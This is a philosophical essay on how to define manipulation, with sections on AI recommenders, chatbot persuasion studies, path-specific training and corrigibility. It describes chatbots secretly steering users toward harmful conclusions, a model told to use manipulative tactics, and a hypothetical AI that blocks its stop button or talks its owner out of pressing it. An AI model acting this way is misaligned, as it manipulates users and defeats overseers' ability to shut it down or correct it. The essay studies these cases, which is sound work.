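Nothing is wrong with that parent's state of mind. The children really would be disappointed, it is reasonable to care about this, and agreeing is a sensible response. Barnhill still counts the case as manipulation. She calls it manipulation of a situation, because the manipulator changes the circumstances so that the ideal response is the one the manipulator wants. She then sets such cases aside, because she has no single account that covers them and the rest. Any definition based on faulty states must also leave these cases out, however much those states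 include, and that is a large concession.

Noggle has tried to close this gap with his Mistake Account, which he defended in a 2025 book and takes up again in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026). It keeps the idea that trickery gives a person a faulty mental state and adds a second kind of mistake, akrasia, or weakness of will, in which a person does one thing while judging that she has better reason to do another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle holds that manipulative pressure works when, and because, the person gives in akratically. If he is right, trickery and pressure both involve a mistake.

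The account fits the parent who has firmly decided against buying a phone but buys it on the twentieth request. It fits Gretel less well, because she makes no mistake in giving in. Hansel's sulk lowers the value she gives the pizzeria from 7 to 3, below the 4 she gives the noodle bar, so giving in is the better choice by her own preferences.

Suppose she also cares about keeping to their agreement to take turns, which makes standing firm worth an extra 2 points to her. Standing firm is then worth 9 points minus whatever the sulk takes off, and giving in is worth 4. With a sulk of 4 points, she judges that she should stand firm, by 5 to 4. If she gives in anyway because she can't face the evening, she acts akratically, and on the Mistake Account Hansel has manipulated her. With a sulk of 6 points, she judges that she should give in, by 4 to 3, so giving in is no longer a mistake and the account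 implies that Hansel doesn't manipulate her, even though he sulks harder.

Noggle could reply that heavy pressure becomes coercion. But some reasonable people would resist the threat of a very bad evening at a pizzeria. The encyclopedia says it remains to be seen whether the claim about akrasia will convince people, and cites Cohen's doubts about it in a 2025 book.

Applied to the patient alone, the Mistake Account does not distinguish the two surgeons either, because if attending only to the survival rate is a mistake, she makes that mistake in both runs.

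### Influence that the person does not notice

A third repair returns to the patient's knowledge, this time using what she knows about the surgeon's influence on her rather than about the operation. In the best-known version, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. As Klenk quotes them, this means influencing people in a way they are not consciously aware of and "couldn't easily become aware of" if they tried to understand what was affecting their decision.

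We can write this as a formula. Let φ be the statement that a certain influence is affecting the person's choice. Let Kφ mean that she knows φ, and let E(Kφ) mean that she could easily come to know it. The influence is hidden if

φ ∧ ¬Kφ ∧ ¬E(Kφ)

In words, it is affecting her choice, she doesn't know that it is, and she could not easily find out.

The logic that Halpern and O'Neill use would need two changes to express this. It can express that something is true at some time during a run, but not how easily a person could discover it, so E would have to be added. K would also have to stand for explicit knowledge, which requires awareness. Otherwise, a patient who had read about framing effects would automatically know that the surgeon's wording was affecting her if this followed from what she knew.

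The formula is not quite a knowledge-state definition. Its first part, φ, is a fact about the influence, and it can be true in one run and false in another that the person cannot tell apart from the first. So the definition could in principle distinguish between episodes that leave her knowing the same things.

This definition does not separate the surgeons, however. In both runs, the wording affects the patient, she doesn't notice it, and it would be equally hard for her to detect. If both influences are hidden, then both surgeons manipulate her on this definition. Counting only the second as manipulative would require a further condition about intention, and that condition would be what distinguishes the two.

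Even so, the view has advantages. It covers subliminal messages, framing effects and other influences that bypass conscious attention. It explains why manipulation seems to threaten autonomy, since people cannot reflect critically on an influence they don't notice. Klenk points out that it also separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which are usually overt.

### Manipulation in plain sight

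Klenk nevertheless rejects the view, because some manipulation is overt. He gives five cases, the first of which is Janice's guilt trip.

In another case, from Gorin, two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one is a recovering alcoholic. Her rival drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, without hiding his aim. During a stressful period she starts drinking again, her work suffers and he gets the promotion.

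Two of Klenk's own cases take place online. Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising, sees more and more ads for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how and why they reach her, but she begins to doubt her plan not to have children. Marianne, a moderate Republican, knows that the radicals she follows on Twitter want to provoke her emotionally, but she still becomes more resentful.

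The fifth case, from Krstić and Saville, is set in the Second World War. American soldiers will fight only if it is common knowledge among them that nobody will defect. Japanese propagandists promise to treat African American defectors well. The African American soldiers see that the promise is false, and the propagandists know this, but they hope the white soldiers won't know that the African American soldiers have seen through it. The resulting distrust leads commanders to withdraw the African American units. In Klenk's reading, the Americans are aware of the scheme throughout but don't know what their comrades know.

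Werner says that Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would classify overt cases as either persuasion, perhaps by bad reasons, or coercion. This may work for Zaire, since the advertisements might prompt Zaire to reconsider something worth reconsidering. It is much less plausible for the recovering alcoholic, whose rival removes none of her options, makes no threat and gives her no reason to think she should drink.

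Klenk's second objection does not depend on accepting his cases. If manipulation has to be hidden, then a car dealer who appeals to a buyer's pride has not manipulated the buyer if the buyer sees through it. Klenk thinks this makes manipulation depend on facts about the wrong person. He also thinks it suggests that victims have a duty to see through manipulators, and that governments should teach the public to be more alert when they ought to be restraining manipulators.

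This objection is weaker than the cases. Deception works the same way, since a liar whom nobody believes has only attempted to deceive, yet nobody concludes that fraud victims are to blame. The view has a more serious problem when the buyer sees through the appeal but still buys the car because of it. It implies that the dealer's influence stopped being manipulation once the buyer noticed it, even though it still worked.

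Defenders of the view that manipulation is hidden influence could require only an attempt to hide the influence, so that a dealer who tried to hide it and failed would still count as manipulative. Klenk considers this change but notes that Susser and his co-authors explicitly reject it, saying that, strictly speaking, manipulation has succeeded only when the target is unaware of it. The change would also not cover the recovering alcoholic's rival, who doesn't try to hide anything.

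### Hidden intentions

Others have proposed that manipulators hide their intentions. Bělohrad holds this view, but it has difficulty with the case of the daughter who fully understands her mother's guilt trip. In Gregory Whitfield's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, the manipulator tries to get someone to will or do something other than what he thinks she wants, and he uses methods that "obscure and render deniable" his intentions towards her.

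The second part is weaker than Bělohrad's condition, because an intention can be obvious and still deniable. A mother who sighs that she will manage on her own can always claim that she meant nothing by it. But according to the encyclopedia, the intention may not be deniable in every case of manipulation. A teenager who nags for a phone is open about wanting one, and it is hard to see why his nagging would stop working, or stop being manipulation, if he could not plausibly deny his intention.

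The patient is equally ignorant of the surgeon's intentions in both runs. She doesn't know that the first surgeon wants to be clear or that the second wants his fee, though only the second has something to hide. To separate them, Whitfield's definition has to rely on what each surgeon is trying to do and whether he is concealing it, which are facts about the surgeons.

### What happens when people can see the tactics

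If manipulation had to be hidden to work, revealing it should stop it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar prediction. In the study, 488 American adults discussed a question of their choice, such as how to manage their money, with a chatbot that secretly steered them towards a harmful conclusion. Before and after the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how true they thought a related statement was.

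About half the participants used an ordinary chat window, and the others used an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM warned them that the chatbot could be manipulative and began to label replies that used a manipulative tactic. They could open any labelled reply to see the tactic's name, the words that used it, how it might be affecting them and what hidden incentive it might serve.

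Participants with the ordinary window moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's conclusion, compared with 3.3 points for those with DISARM, a reduction of 78%. After adjusting for topic, the difference was 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3).

Disclosure removed most of the effect, but perhaps not all. The standard error that Smith and colleagues report implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 6.2 for the remaining 3.3 points. This remainder is hard to interpret because the chatbot had already replied three times before the warning appeared, so some of the movement may have happened while its influence was still hidden. Smith and colleagues also had no group that talked to a neutral chatbot, so they can't rule out that some people would have moved as far in any conversation on the subject.

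Other results suggest that people can recognise an influence without resisting it. Participants with DISARM thought much less of the chatbot's ethics and intentions, but their willingness to act on its advice fell by less. They showed no resistance in 40.5% of their messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%. Those who resisted less tended to move further towards its conclusion, though this correlation does not show that resisting protected anyone. Smith and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people who learned of an adviser's bias felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. Similarly, Shi and colleagues found that some users accept, or even prefer, tactics they have recognised.

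The protection may be hard to reproduce outside the laboratory. DISARM did not have to detect anything, because the researchers took the labels from the chatbot's own plan for each reply. When two of the researchers tried to label 100 replies by reading the text, their labels matched only moderately, and a language model's labels hardly matched theirs. The influence was therefore hard to identify reliably even for people looking for it, which fits the second half of Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition.

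The experiment is good evidence that this kind of influence depends heavily on people not recognising it. It is weaker evidence about guilt trips and nagging, because participants could ignore the chatbot without consequence, whereas Gretel has to sit through dinner with Hansel. It also cannot show that manipulation must be hidden. After the warning, the chatbot kept using the same kinds of tactics for the same harmful purpose. If those tactics still influenced someone who had read the labels, the hidden-influence view implies that she was no longer being manipulated.

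## Criteria based on the process of influence

A process-based criterion depends on how an influence came about or how it works, not on the state it leaves the person in. It can therefore distinguish between the two surgeons who quote the survival rate. Their patients end up in the same state, but one surgeon chose his words to be clear and the other to earn his fee.

### Whether the influence tracks reasons

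Gorin proposes that manipulation is a process of influence that fails to track reasons. In one of his examples, Carlos has just had a worrying performance review. At the office party, he tells his boss, Lucinda, that her reorganisation of the company's distribution system was brilliant. He believes this, and she has already heard it from many other people. But he would have said the same if he had thought her incompetent, because he only wants her to like him.

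Carlos's praise is like a broken thermometer that always shows 20 degrees. In a room at 20 degrees, the reading is correct only by luck. Gorin similarly calls it "normative luck" when manipulated people do what they have good reason to do.

We could therefore ask whether the influencer would have pushed the person in the same direction even without a good reason for her to go that way. The surgeon who wants his fee would have sought the patient's agreement even if she had been better off without the operation. James would have used bad arguments on Jacques if they had been more likely to work.

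This question is mostly about the result the influencer wants, rather than his methods. Suppose a father correctly believes that his daughter should see a doctor, and makes her feel guilty until she goes. He would not have done this if she had been well, so his influence tracks her reasons for going, but the guilt trip still seems manipulative.

A criterion can also count influence that isn't manipulative. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a marketer who puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a new medicine. He isn't manipulating the people who walk past, though he need not care whether the medicine would suit all of them.

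### Whether it interferes with responding to reasons

Another criterion counts influence as manipulation if it makes a person worse at responding to reasons. This explains what is wrong with the brother's talk about the commute, which leads his sister to neglect the hours. The criterion is close to the view that manipulators bypass or subvert reason, and it has the same difficulty with the case of Jacques, who responds perfectly well to James's arguments.

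It also can't distinguish between the surgeons, because their words affect both patients in the same way. A criterion that distinguishes between them has to depend on how the influencer selected the influence, not only on how it works on the person.

### Whether the influencer meant to reveal reasons

Klenk himself argues that a manipulator chooses a method because it works, without caring whether it reveals reasons to the other person. A method reveals reasons if it makes her more likely to do what she has reason to do, and to do it because she recognises those reasons. A picture or a display of emotion can reveal reasons, just as an argument can. Mike might use guilt to help Janice see that she should return the money she embezzled. In the holiday case, though, he uses guilt because it gets her to stay at home.

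In this paper, Klenk calls the manipulator's attitude negligence and defines it with two conditions. An influencer manipulates someone if he fails to meet at least one of them:

- If the method had not revealed reasons to her, he would have chosen a different one.
- If he had chosen a method, it would have revealed reasons to her.

If new research showed that patients misunderstand survival rates, the surgeon who wants to be clear would change his wording, as the condition about switching methods requires. The surgeon who wants his fee would keep the same wording as long as patients kept agreeing.

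The conditions work less well for another of Klenk's examples. A politician who doesn't care about the environment discovers that voters do, and that they respond to good arguments. She gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins. Klenk counts this as manipulation, but she seems to meet both conditions. Her arguments reveal reasons, and if they had not, these voters would have rejected them and she would have tried something else.

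We could fix this by asking whether the politician would have used bad arguments if they had worked just as well. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, solves it differently, by replacing negligence with indifference. He now defines manipulation as influence that aims at a goal by means that are not chosen in order to reveal reasons. The politician chose her arguments because they win votes.

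The later definition also deals better with a case that troubled Klenk earlier, in which we can influence Mr Spock, the strictly logical character from *Star Trek*, only by sending him written proofs. Klenk thinks we could still manipulate Spock. To allow for this, he added the condition that the method reveal reasons. But every proof reveals reasons, so we would always meet that condition. Under the later definition, it matters only why we sent the proof.

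### The five cases

The table applies the three criteria to the cases from the beginning.

| Case | Would the influencer have pushed regardless of the person's reasons? | Does the influence interfere with responding to reasons? | Does something other than revealing reasons explain the method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The adviser's one-sided truths | Yes | Arguably, because the client sees only half of the reasons | Yes |
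| The brother's talk about the commute | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mike's guilt trip | Perhaps not | Yes, if guilt gives her parents' worry too much weight | Yes |
| The video service's recommendations | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| The seller's pine scent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Mike sincerely thinks that Janice should save her money. He might have let her go without interfering if she had been rich. If so, his influence tracks a reason she really has. The video service's users may respond to reasons just as well after the system has changed their tastes, but they will respond to different reasons.

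Klenk's criterion gives the expected answer in all five cases, but it also counts much else as manipulation. Someone who dresses up for a job interview usually does so to make a good impression, not to reveal reasons for hiring him. Klenk accepts results like this. He thinks that lovers, bantering friends and the parents of young children often manipulate one another, and that this is wrong only where the context calls for persuasion instead.

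### Which reasons count

A person who pressures someone may also reveal a good reason to comply. In one of Klenk's examples, Mark tells his wife, Carola, that he will hurt himself unless she eats the food he has cooked. If he means it, she now has a strong reason to eat, and his threat reveals it. Hansel's sulk gives Gretel a weaker reason of the same kind.

Klenk can answer that Mark made the threat because it would work. But an employer who offers overtime pay also does so because it will work, and few people would call that manipulative. If the account exempts the employer because the pay is a genuine reason to work late, it needs a further explanation of why Mark's threat is different. The obvious explanation is that Mark makes things worse for Carola if she refuses, which has nothing to do with whether he reveals reasons.

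We also have to decide which standard to judge reasons by. According to Klenk, Nathan Hanna thinks objective norms are the relevant ones for manipulation. Jacques probably had no good reason to kill himself by an objective standard, and James revealed none. But Jacques did have a reason by his own standard if God did not exist, and James helped him see it.

Using the influencer's view would again excuse the racist principal, who may sincerely believe that he is helping the student see a reason to be afraid. Klenk's earlier account avoids this by requiring that the method actually reveal reasons, but it also counts a teacher who presents a faulty proof in good faith as a manipulator.

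### Nudges

A nudge steers people by changing how they encounter their options, without removing any. In Klenk's example, a school cafeteria manager knows that pupils eat more of whatever he puts in certain places, so he puts the healthy food there.

The manager's influence tracks reasons in one sense, because he would have promoted something else if it had been healthier. But he chose the arrangement because it gets pupils to eat salad, not to help them see why they should, so Klenk considers him arguably manipulative. By contrast, a label showing how much sugar a pudding contains can influence pupils by giving them a reason.

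Defaults are harder to classify. Carroll and colleagues give the example of organ donation, where changing the default on the form greatly increases registrations because of inertia and the effort of changing one's status. Inertia is not a reason to donate. But every form has some default, and a government might choose the one that matches what most people say they want. It would then respect people's reasons without revealing any to them. Klenk's criterion does not obviously allow for this, which suggests that an influencer can have legitimate purposes other than revealing reasons.

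### Manipulation that nobody intends

Suppose a subscription service uses a program to test hundreds of versions of its cancellation page and keep whichever loses the fewest customers. The winning version hides the cancel button at the bottom of a third screen. Nobody at the company has looked at the page or wanted to trap anyone, so a definition that requires an intention to manipulate doesn't cover this case.

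Klenk's definition covers influence that nobody intended, because it requires only that the influence not be accidental, and an influence can be non-accidental if it has a function. The cancellation page has its current design because that design kept customers from leaving, so keeping them is its function. A video recommender likewise has the function of keeping people watching, whatever its designers intended.

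Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson also defend an account of manipulation that does not require intention, in their 2022 chapter *Manipulative Machines*. The short version, *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, tests the idea on a man called Daniel. Another person's behaviour suddenly fills him with a desire to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a former relationship. That person has influenced his desires in a way that bypasses his rational decision-making, but has not manipulated him. Removing intention from the usual definition is therefore not enough.

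One natural fix is to require that the feature exist because of its effect on people. The cancel button is on the third screen because of its effect on customers, but the person who affected Daniel was not behaving that way because of its effect on him. Klenk says the chapter takes a perspective related to his own.

But a page's function can't be all that determines whether it is manipulative. Suppose the program's tests had favoured a page with a clear list of prices and a large cancel button, because customers who trusted the company stayed longer. The program would have selected this page in the same way, regardless of whether it revealed reasons. On Klenk's account, the clear page is therefore just as manipulative as the one with the hidden button, which is hard to believe. He acknowledges that it is still a challenge to avoid classifying too many AI systems as manipulative.

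We could add that the influence must work by something other than revealing reasons. The page with the hidden button would then still count as manipulative, but the page with the price list, the politician with her good arguments, and James would not.

### Training a system to ignore part of its influence

A company could also try to change its software's incentive to influence people. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a way to do this when designers know which part of the world they do not want a system to use.

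They call a part of the world's state delicate if it is hard to write down a reward for it and deliberate action can easily harm it. A user's political beliefs may be an example. Designers may know exactly how to price the bandwidth a recommendation uses, but they would struggle to say which political beliefs users should have, and it might be wrong for them to try.

Let A be the system's action, S the ordinary part of the state, Z the delicate part and R the reward. For a single decision, the causal diagram includes two paths:

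A → S → R

A → Z → R

The system has an incentive to control a variable whenever a path of arrows runs from its action to its reward through that variable. Here it has an incentive to control Z. Farquhar and colleagues remove it by training the system on a diagram without the arrow from A to Z:

A → S → R

Z → R

(Over several steps, S can also affect Z, so they remove the arrows that would carry the action's influence into Z by that route as well.)

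The delicate state can still affect the reward, but the training treats it as beyond the system's control. It gives Z the value that it would have had if the system had taken some default action, ā. If U is the total reward, the path-specific effect of an action a is

U(a, Z(ā)) − U(ā, Z(ā))

The first term is the reward from action a if the delicate state developed as it would have under ā, and the second is the reward from ā. The second term is the same for every action, so the system only has to maximise the first.

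For example, suppose a recommender can choose between two actions. Action 1 earns 5 points directly, from clicks on what it shows now, and another 4 by shifting the user's tastes towards things that get more clicks. Action 2 earns 7 points directly and, like the default action, leaves her tastes unchanged.

| | Direct reward | Reward through shifted tastes | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
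|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Action 2 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

Ordinary training favours action 1, by 9 to 7. Path-specific training favours action 2, by 7 to 5.

Path-specific training only removes the system's reward for shifting the user's tastes, whereas a penalty for moving her away from the tastes she would have had under the null policy discourages the shift itself. If a third action earned 8 points directly and also transformed the user's tastes, a system trained with the path-specific method would choose it.

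Accidental shifts therefore remain possible, and a system can exploit them afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short way is worth 10 points, but someone is standing on it, and the long way is worth 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way, while an agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way. But if the second agent sometimes acts at random and knocks the person into the river by accident, it will then take the short way. Similarly, a recommender that had changed someone's tastes by accident would exploit the new tastes.

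Farquhar and colleagues say that their method makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to damage it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure but survives fumbling. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, because most people can think critically while others try to influence them in many directions. But they also say that if the content a user finds most interesting happens to be radicalising, the system will radicalise him without having any incentive to do so.

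User preferences were not stable in their own simulation, which had ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift in preferences. Path-specific training caused less drift than ordinary training, without making the recommendations meaningfully less accurate, but it did not eliminate the drift.

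The approach also has practical difficulties. Experiments alone can't reveal how much reward passes through the delicate state, except for effects within a single step, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions. They also have to decide what to treat as delicate, observe it at least partly, and choose a default action. Carroll and colleagues describe methods of this kind as hiding an incentive from the system rather than removing it, since the system plans with a causal model that its designers know to be wrong.

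A recommender trained this way has no incentive to change its users' tastes. It would still be manipulative on Klenk's account if it chose whatever earned the most clicks, because its choices would not be aimed at revealing reasons to users.

### Whether an explainer can be indifferent to what people think

Steven Byrnes, who objected to Harms's comparison of values, has also argued that a good explainer must care what the listener ends up thinking. For instance, a tutor teaching fractions checks whether her pupil has understood and tries another example if he has not.

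Suppose an AI tutor earns points when a pupil passes a test, and its designers have marked all the pupil's beliefs as delicate. A clear explanation helps him pass only by changing what he believes. Path-specific training scores each of the tutor's actions as if the pupil's beliefs had developed the way they would under a default action, such as saying nothing. A clear explanation therefore gets the same score as a string of nonsense.

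A possible reply is that designers could count political opinions as delicate but not beliefs about fractions. This would work for a mathematics tutor, but the two kinds of belief are harder to separate in a conversation about a new tax. What someone understands about the tax will affect whether she supports it, so a system whose goal is for her to understand it also has an incentive that runs through her opinions.

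Another option is to reward the system for the listener's understanding but not for her agreement. After the conversation, it might earn points if she could state the best arguments on each side, whichever side she took. This fits Klenk's idea that persuaders want people to change their minds by seeing reasons. The system would still have an incentive to affect her beliefs, and it might coach her to pass the test without understanding much. But it would gain nothing directly from her reaching one conclusion rather than the other.

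I think that is the more promising reply in principle, though it suits only explainers with no stake in the decision.

### How researchers measure the process

In their 2023 paper on manipulation by AI systems, Carroll and colleagues distinguish four axes along which definitions vary. The table gives a way to measure each axis and a difficulty with it.

| Axis | Question | Possible measure | Difficulty |
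|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Would influencing people increase the system's reward in training? | Draw a causal diagram and look for paths to the reward that run through people | It is often unclear which diagram is right |
| Intent | Does the system reason or plan about how its behaviour serves an objective? | See whether it adapts its behaviour so as to keep its influence | Its goals and its model of the world may be only implicit |
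| Covertness | Are people unaware of how the system is trying to change them? | Ask them, or test how well they understand the system | They may be mistaken, or the question may prompt them to say yes |
| Harm | Would the person have been better off without the action? | Compare her with how she would otherwise have developed | People change anyway, and many changes are good |

Incentives and intent concern how a system comes to influence a person, while harm concerns the effect on that person. An incentive is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. A system may have an incentive to manipulate but never learn to act on it, and a language model may copy manipulative behaviour from its training text even though its objective doesn't single out that behaviour. Carroll and colleagues still consider incentives crucial, because they expect incentives to produce much of the manipulation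 that systems learn in practice.

In their study of Gemini 3 Pro, Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative tactics and also measured whether people changed their minds, which makes it possible to test whether more manipulative conversations had more effect. They ran nine studies on public policy, investments and health supplements, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India.

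Each participant gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The others exchanged at least five messages with Gemini, which tried to persuade them. The researchers had instructed it to use manipulative tactics with about half of them. Participants then gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment.

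In the policy conversations, this instruction made Gemini use the tactics far more often but did not make it more effective. Both versions beat the cards on three of the four measures, and the difference between the two versions was not significant on any of these.

The results for the other topics were mixed. The version told to manipulate was better at strengthening people's existing views about investments and at reversing their preferences between supplements. It was no better at reversing views about investments or at getting people to stake their own money. On supplements, the version not told to manipulate strengthened people's preferences less often than the cards did.

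The results also varied by tactic. Participants were less likely to move towards Gemini's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned other people or made participants doubt their surroundings. These are correlations. Gemini may, for instance, have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting. The researchers also did not adjust for the number of tests they ran.

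So using manipulative tactics more often did not reliably go with greater effect. The study had no honest persuader, so it cannot show whether manipulation is more effective than honest persuasion. Both versions of Gemini had a hidden goal and argued for one side regardless of what the participant had reason to think. By Gorin's or Klenk's standard, both were manipulating people, even in replies that contained none of the tactics. Counting tactics measures the means a system uses, so it would miss a system that pursued a hidden goal with good arguments, as Klenk's politician does.

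The European Union's AI Act sets criteria for both technique and effect. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. It prohibits them if their aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead people to decisions that they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. According to the Act's preamble, the provider need not have intended the harm. This makes it easier to apply the Act to the cancellation page that nobody designed, although a technique found by automatic testing may not count as "purposefully" manipulative. If the page costs each customer only a few euros, the harm may also be too small to count as significant. Akbulut and colleagues looked for smaller effects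 than the Act requires, partly because small harms to many individuals can add up to a large one for society.

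## Criteria based on the person's agency

Process-based criteria depend on how an influence came about, which is often hard to discover. An agency-based criterion depends instead on whether the resulting choice or value is still the person's own. This fits the common complaint that victims of manipulation end up carrying out someone else's plan. It can also be applied without knowing the aims of a surgeon or a recommender.

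An agency-based criterion can also distinguish between people who know the same things. The two women who heard the same talk about the commute knew the same facts about the jobs, but the talk moved only one of them away from the choice she would have made on reflection. However, it is hard to explain what makes a choice someone's own.

### Keeping the ability to choose and correct

While trying to define corrigibility, Max Harms proposed comparing a person's values with those she would have under the null policy. He defines a corrigible AI system as one that robustly acts to empower its principal (the person it answers to) to "freely fix flaws" in the system's structure, thoughts and actions.

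Suppose Ada owns an AI system that makes paperclips and has a stop button. The system scores 100 points if she presses the button and it shuts down. Otherwise, it scores a point for every paperclip. If it could make millions of paperclips, it would do better by keeping her from pressing the button. It could encase the button in concrete or talk her out of wanting to press it.

The concrete would take away Ada's power to correct the system, but the talk would not, since she could still press the button whenever she liked. Without the word "freely", Harms would not rule out the talk.

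He explains that a person acts freely only if nothing outside her constrains her, manipulates her values, or controls how she processes information so as to screen off certain outcomes. This explanation uses the idea of manipulation, which is not a problem in a definition of corrigibility. But defining manipulation as influence that stops someone from choosing freely would then be circular.

We could drop the word "freely" and ask only whether the person can still choose otherwise and later change her mind. This test is easier to check, but it misses most of the cases discussed so far. Janice could have got on the plane, and she could book another trip next month. The sister could still take the second job. The test also counts good advice about anything permanent as manipulation. A surgeon who honestly persuades a patient to have a gangrenous toe removed leads her to a decision she can never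 reverse.

We could also remove the system's motive by giving it the same score whether or not Ada presses the button, much as path-specific training does. But this does not tell us what manipulation is, and it would not work for Mike, because nobody can adjust his score.

### What the person would endorse on reflection

The philosopher Christian Tarsney proposes a standard that does not mention freedom. According to Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, a statement is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move a person's behaviour further from what she would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions". There are two such conditions:

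- Someone has presented her with all the available information relevant to the choice.
- She has had enough time to deliberate, given how difficult the choice is.

"Available" means available to humanity as a whole, for example on the public internet. Tarsney doesn't assume that the person draws the right conclusions from this information, or even reasons well. He keeps the conditions modest so that researchers could roughly create them and see what people decide. If the standard were what is good for people, it would allow a system to exaggerate the health benefits of exercise to get them to exercise, and the system's developers would in effect be imposing their own values.

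To apply the definition, we compare what the person chooses with what she would have chosen if the speaker had said nothing. Without her brother's talk, the sister would have taken the second job. His talk was manipulative if she would consider the first job worse after a quiet week with all the facts. The same talk is not manipulative for a woman who would, on reflection, give the commute double weight. The definition also covers influence that people notice, because Tarsney thinks advertisements and political messages can manipulate people who know what is happening.

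However, the definition does not distinguish between the two surgeons. It counts both as manipulating the patient if she would refuse the operation under semi-ideal conditions, and neither if she would agree to it. It also does not count the father's guilt trip that gets his daughter to see a doctor as manipulation, as long as she would agree on reflection that she should go.

Tarsney judges outcomes rather than processes. He points out that people might trust an AI system so much that they follow its advice without deliberating, and still make wise choices. He also wants a standard for systems whose beliefs and intentions, if they have any, are very hard to establish, so it is an advantage that his doesn't depend on the influencer's aims.

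His parallel definition of deception covers some cases that his definition of manipulation does not. A statement is deceptive if it tends to move a person's beliefs on some question further from those she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. A system that exaggerates the benefits of exercise therefore deceives people about exercise, even if they would endorse exercising more. The father who uses guilt without giving his daughter any false beliefs neither deceives nor manipulates her by these definitions.

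The baker who rented the left shop raises a different problem. Under semi-ideal conditions, she would have read everything public about both shops, but not the landlord's private plan for the right one. She would not know whether he would renovate it, so by her cautious rule she would still endorse renting the left one. The definition therefore does not count his promise as manipulative. We could add everything the speaker knows to the available information, but researchers would then need access to the speaker's secrets to create the conditions.

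Brainwashing is even harder for a definition based on knowledge to capture. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), Steven Byrnes imagines an AI that brainwashes someone into deeply wanting to maximise paperclips. If this happened to Ada, and we then gave her all the public information about paperclips and a month to think, she would still endorse making them. The brainwashing therefore passes the test if we ask Ada after she has been brainwashed.

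It fails if we ask Ada as she was before, which is the right result. But when a system influences someone over many years, we have to choose which earlier version of that person to ask, and this raises the same problems as choosing which of a user's past tastes to protect from a recommender.

To measure any of this, researchers would have to compare people's choices before they saw a system's output, after they saw it, and under conditions close to semi-ideal. Tarsney estimates that this would take at least thousands of hours of human work for a single model. He therefore suggests training AI systems to add missing context to what other systems tell people.

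### Preserving the person's power

An influence might instead be acceptable if it does not reduce a person's empowerment, or ability to get what she wants. One simple measure counts the outcomes she could reliably bring about. If there are n, her empowerment is log₂ n bits, so doubling the number of outcomes adds one bit.

Jacob Cannell defends empowerment as a goal for AI systems in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022). The idea is attractive because money, health and free time help with almost any goal, so a system would not need to know exactly what people want.

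This measure wrongly implies that Mike empowered Janice by making her feel guilty. If she had gone to Brazil, she would have spent her savings. Because she didn't go, she still has them, and she can do more next month than she otherwise could have.

Ada's case is a worse problem. Suppose she pursues her new goal skilfully, opens a factory, hires engineers and becomes rich. She can bring about more outcomes than before, and she is very good at getting what she now wants. Her money would even have helped with her old goals, if she still had them. But she has lost those goals, and measuring what she is able to get would not reveal this.

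Byrnes makes a similar point about Abram Demski's "Vingean agency", the idea that we recognise an agent when we can predict the result of its behaviour more easily than its steps. For example, we may be sure that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without being able to predict the grandmaster's moves. Ada's plan for making paperclips could be just as clever and unpredictable, so she would still count as an agent.

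The philosopher Harry Frankfurt held that free will depends on a person's psychological structure when she acts, such as whether she wants to be moved by the desire that moves her. On this kind of view, a goal is Ada's own only if she identifies with it. But a thorough brainwasher could also make her glad to want paperclips. *Carving a Life from Legacy* (Cyr, 2018) discusses this objection through a science fiction story by Greg Egan.

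The objection resembles the argument from identical knowledge states, but it also applies to criteria based on desires and attitudes to desires. If years of working with paperclips had given another woman the same beliefs, desires and attitudes to her desires as Ada, no description of their present minds could explain why only Ada's goal came from manipulation.

### Manipulation that leaves someone freer

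Suppose Tonya has left an abusive partner who controlled her money and kept her away from her friends, but she is about to go back to him. Irving has tried to reason with her and failed, so he makes her feel guilty about what her return would do to the sister who took her in. She doesn't go back. A year later, she has a job, her own bank account and her friends, and she is glad she stayed away.

Irving has increased Tonya's power to get what she wants and her freedom to change her mind later. She would probably endorse her choice under semi-ideal conditions. By all three criteria, therefore, he did not manipulate her, although he used the same method on her as Mike used on Janice.

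The view that Irving manipulated Tonya but was justified is more plausible than the view that, because he helped her, he did not manipulate her. Tonya could be glad about the result and still resent the method, and we would expect Irving to have tried honest persuasion first. An influence's overall effect on a person's autonomy helps determine whether it was right, but not whether it was manipulation.

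A defender of the agency criteria could consider only Tonya's autonomy on the evening she decided, before the benefits arrived. Guilt may have distorted that decision, but fear of her partner may already have been distorting it, and the guilt may have brought her closer to the choice she would have made without the fear.

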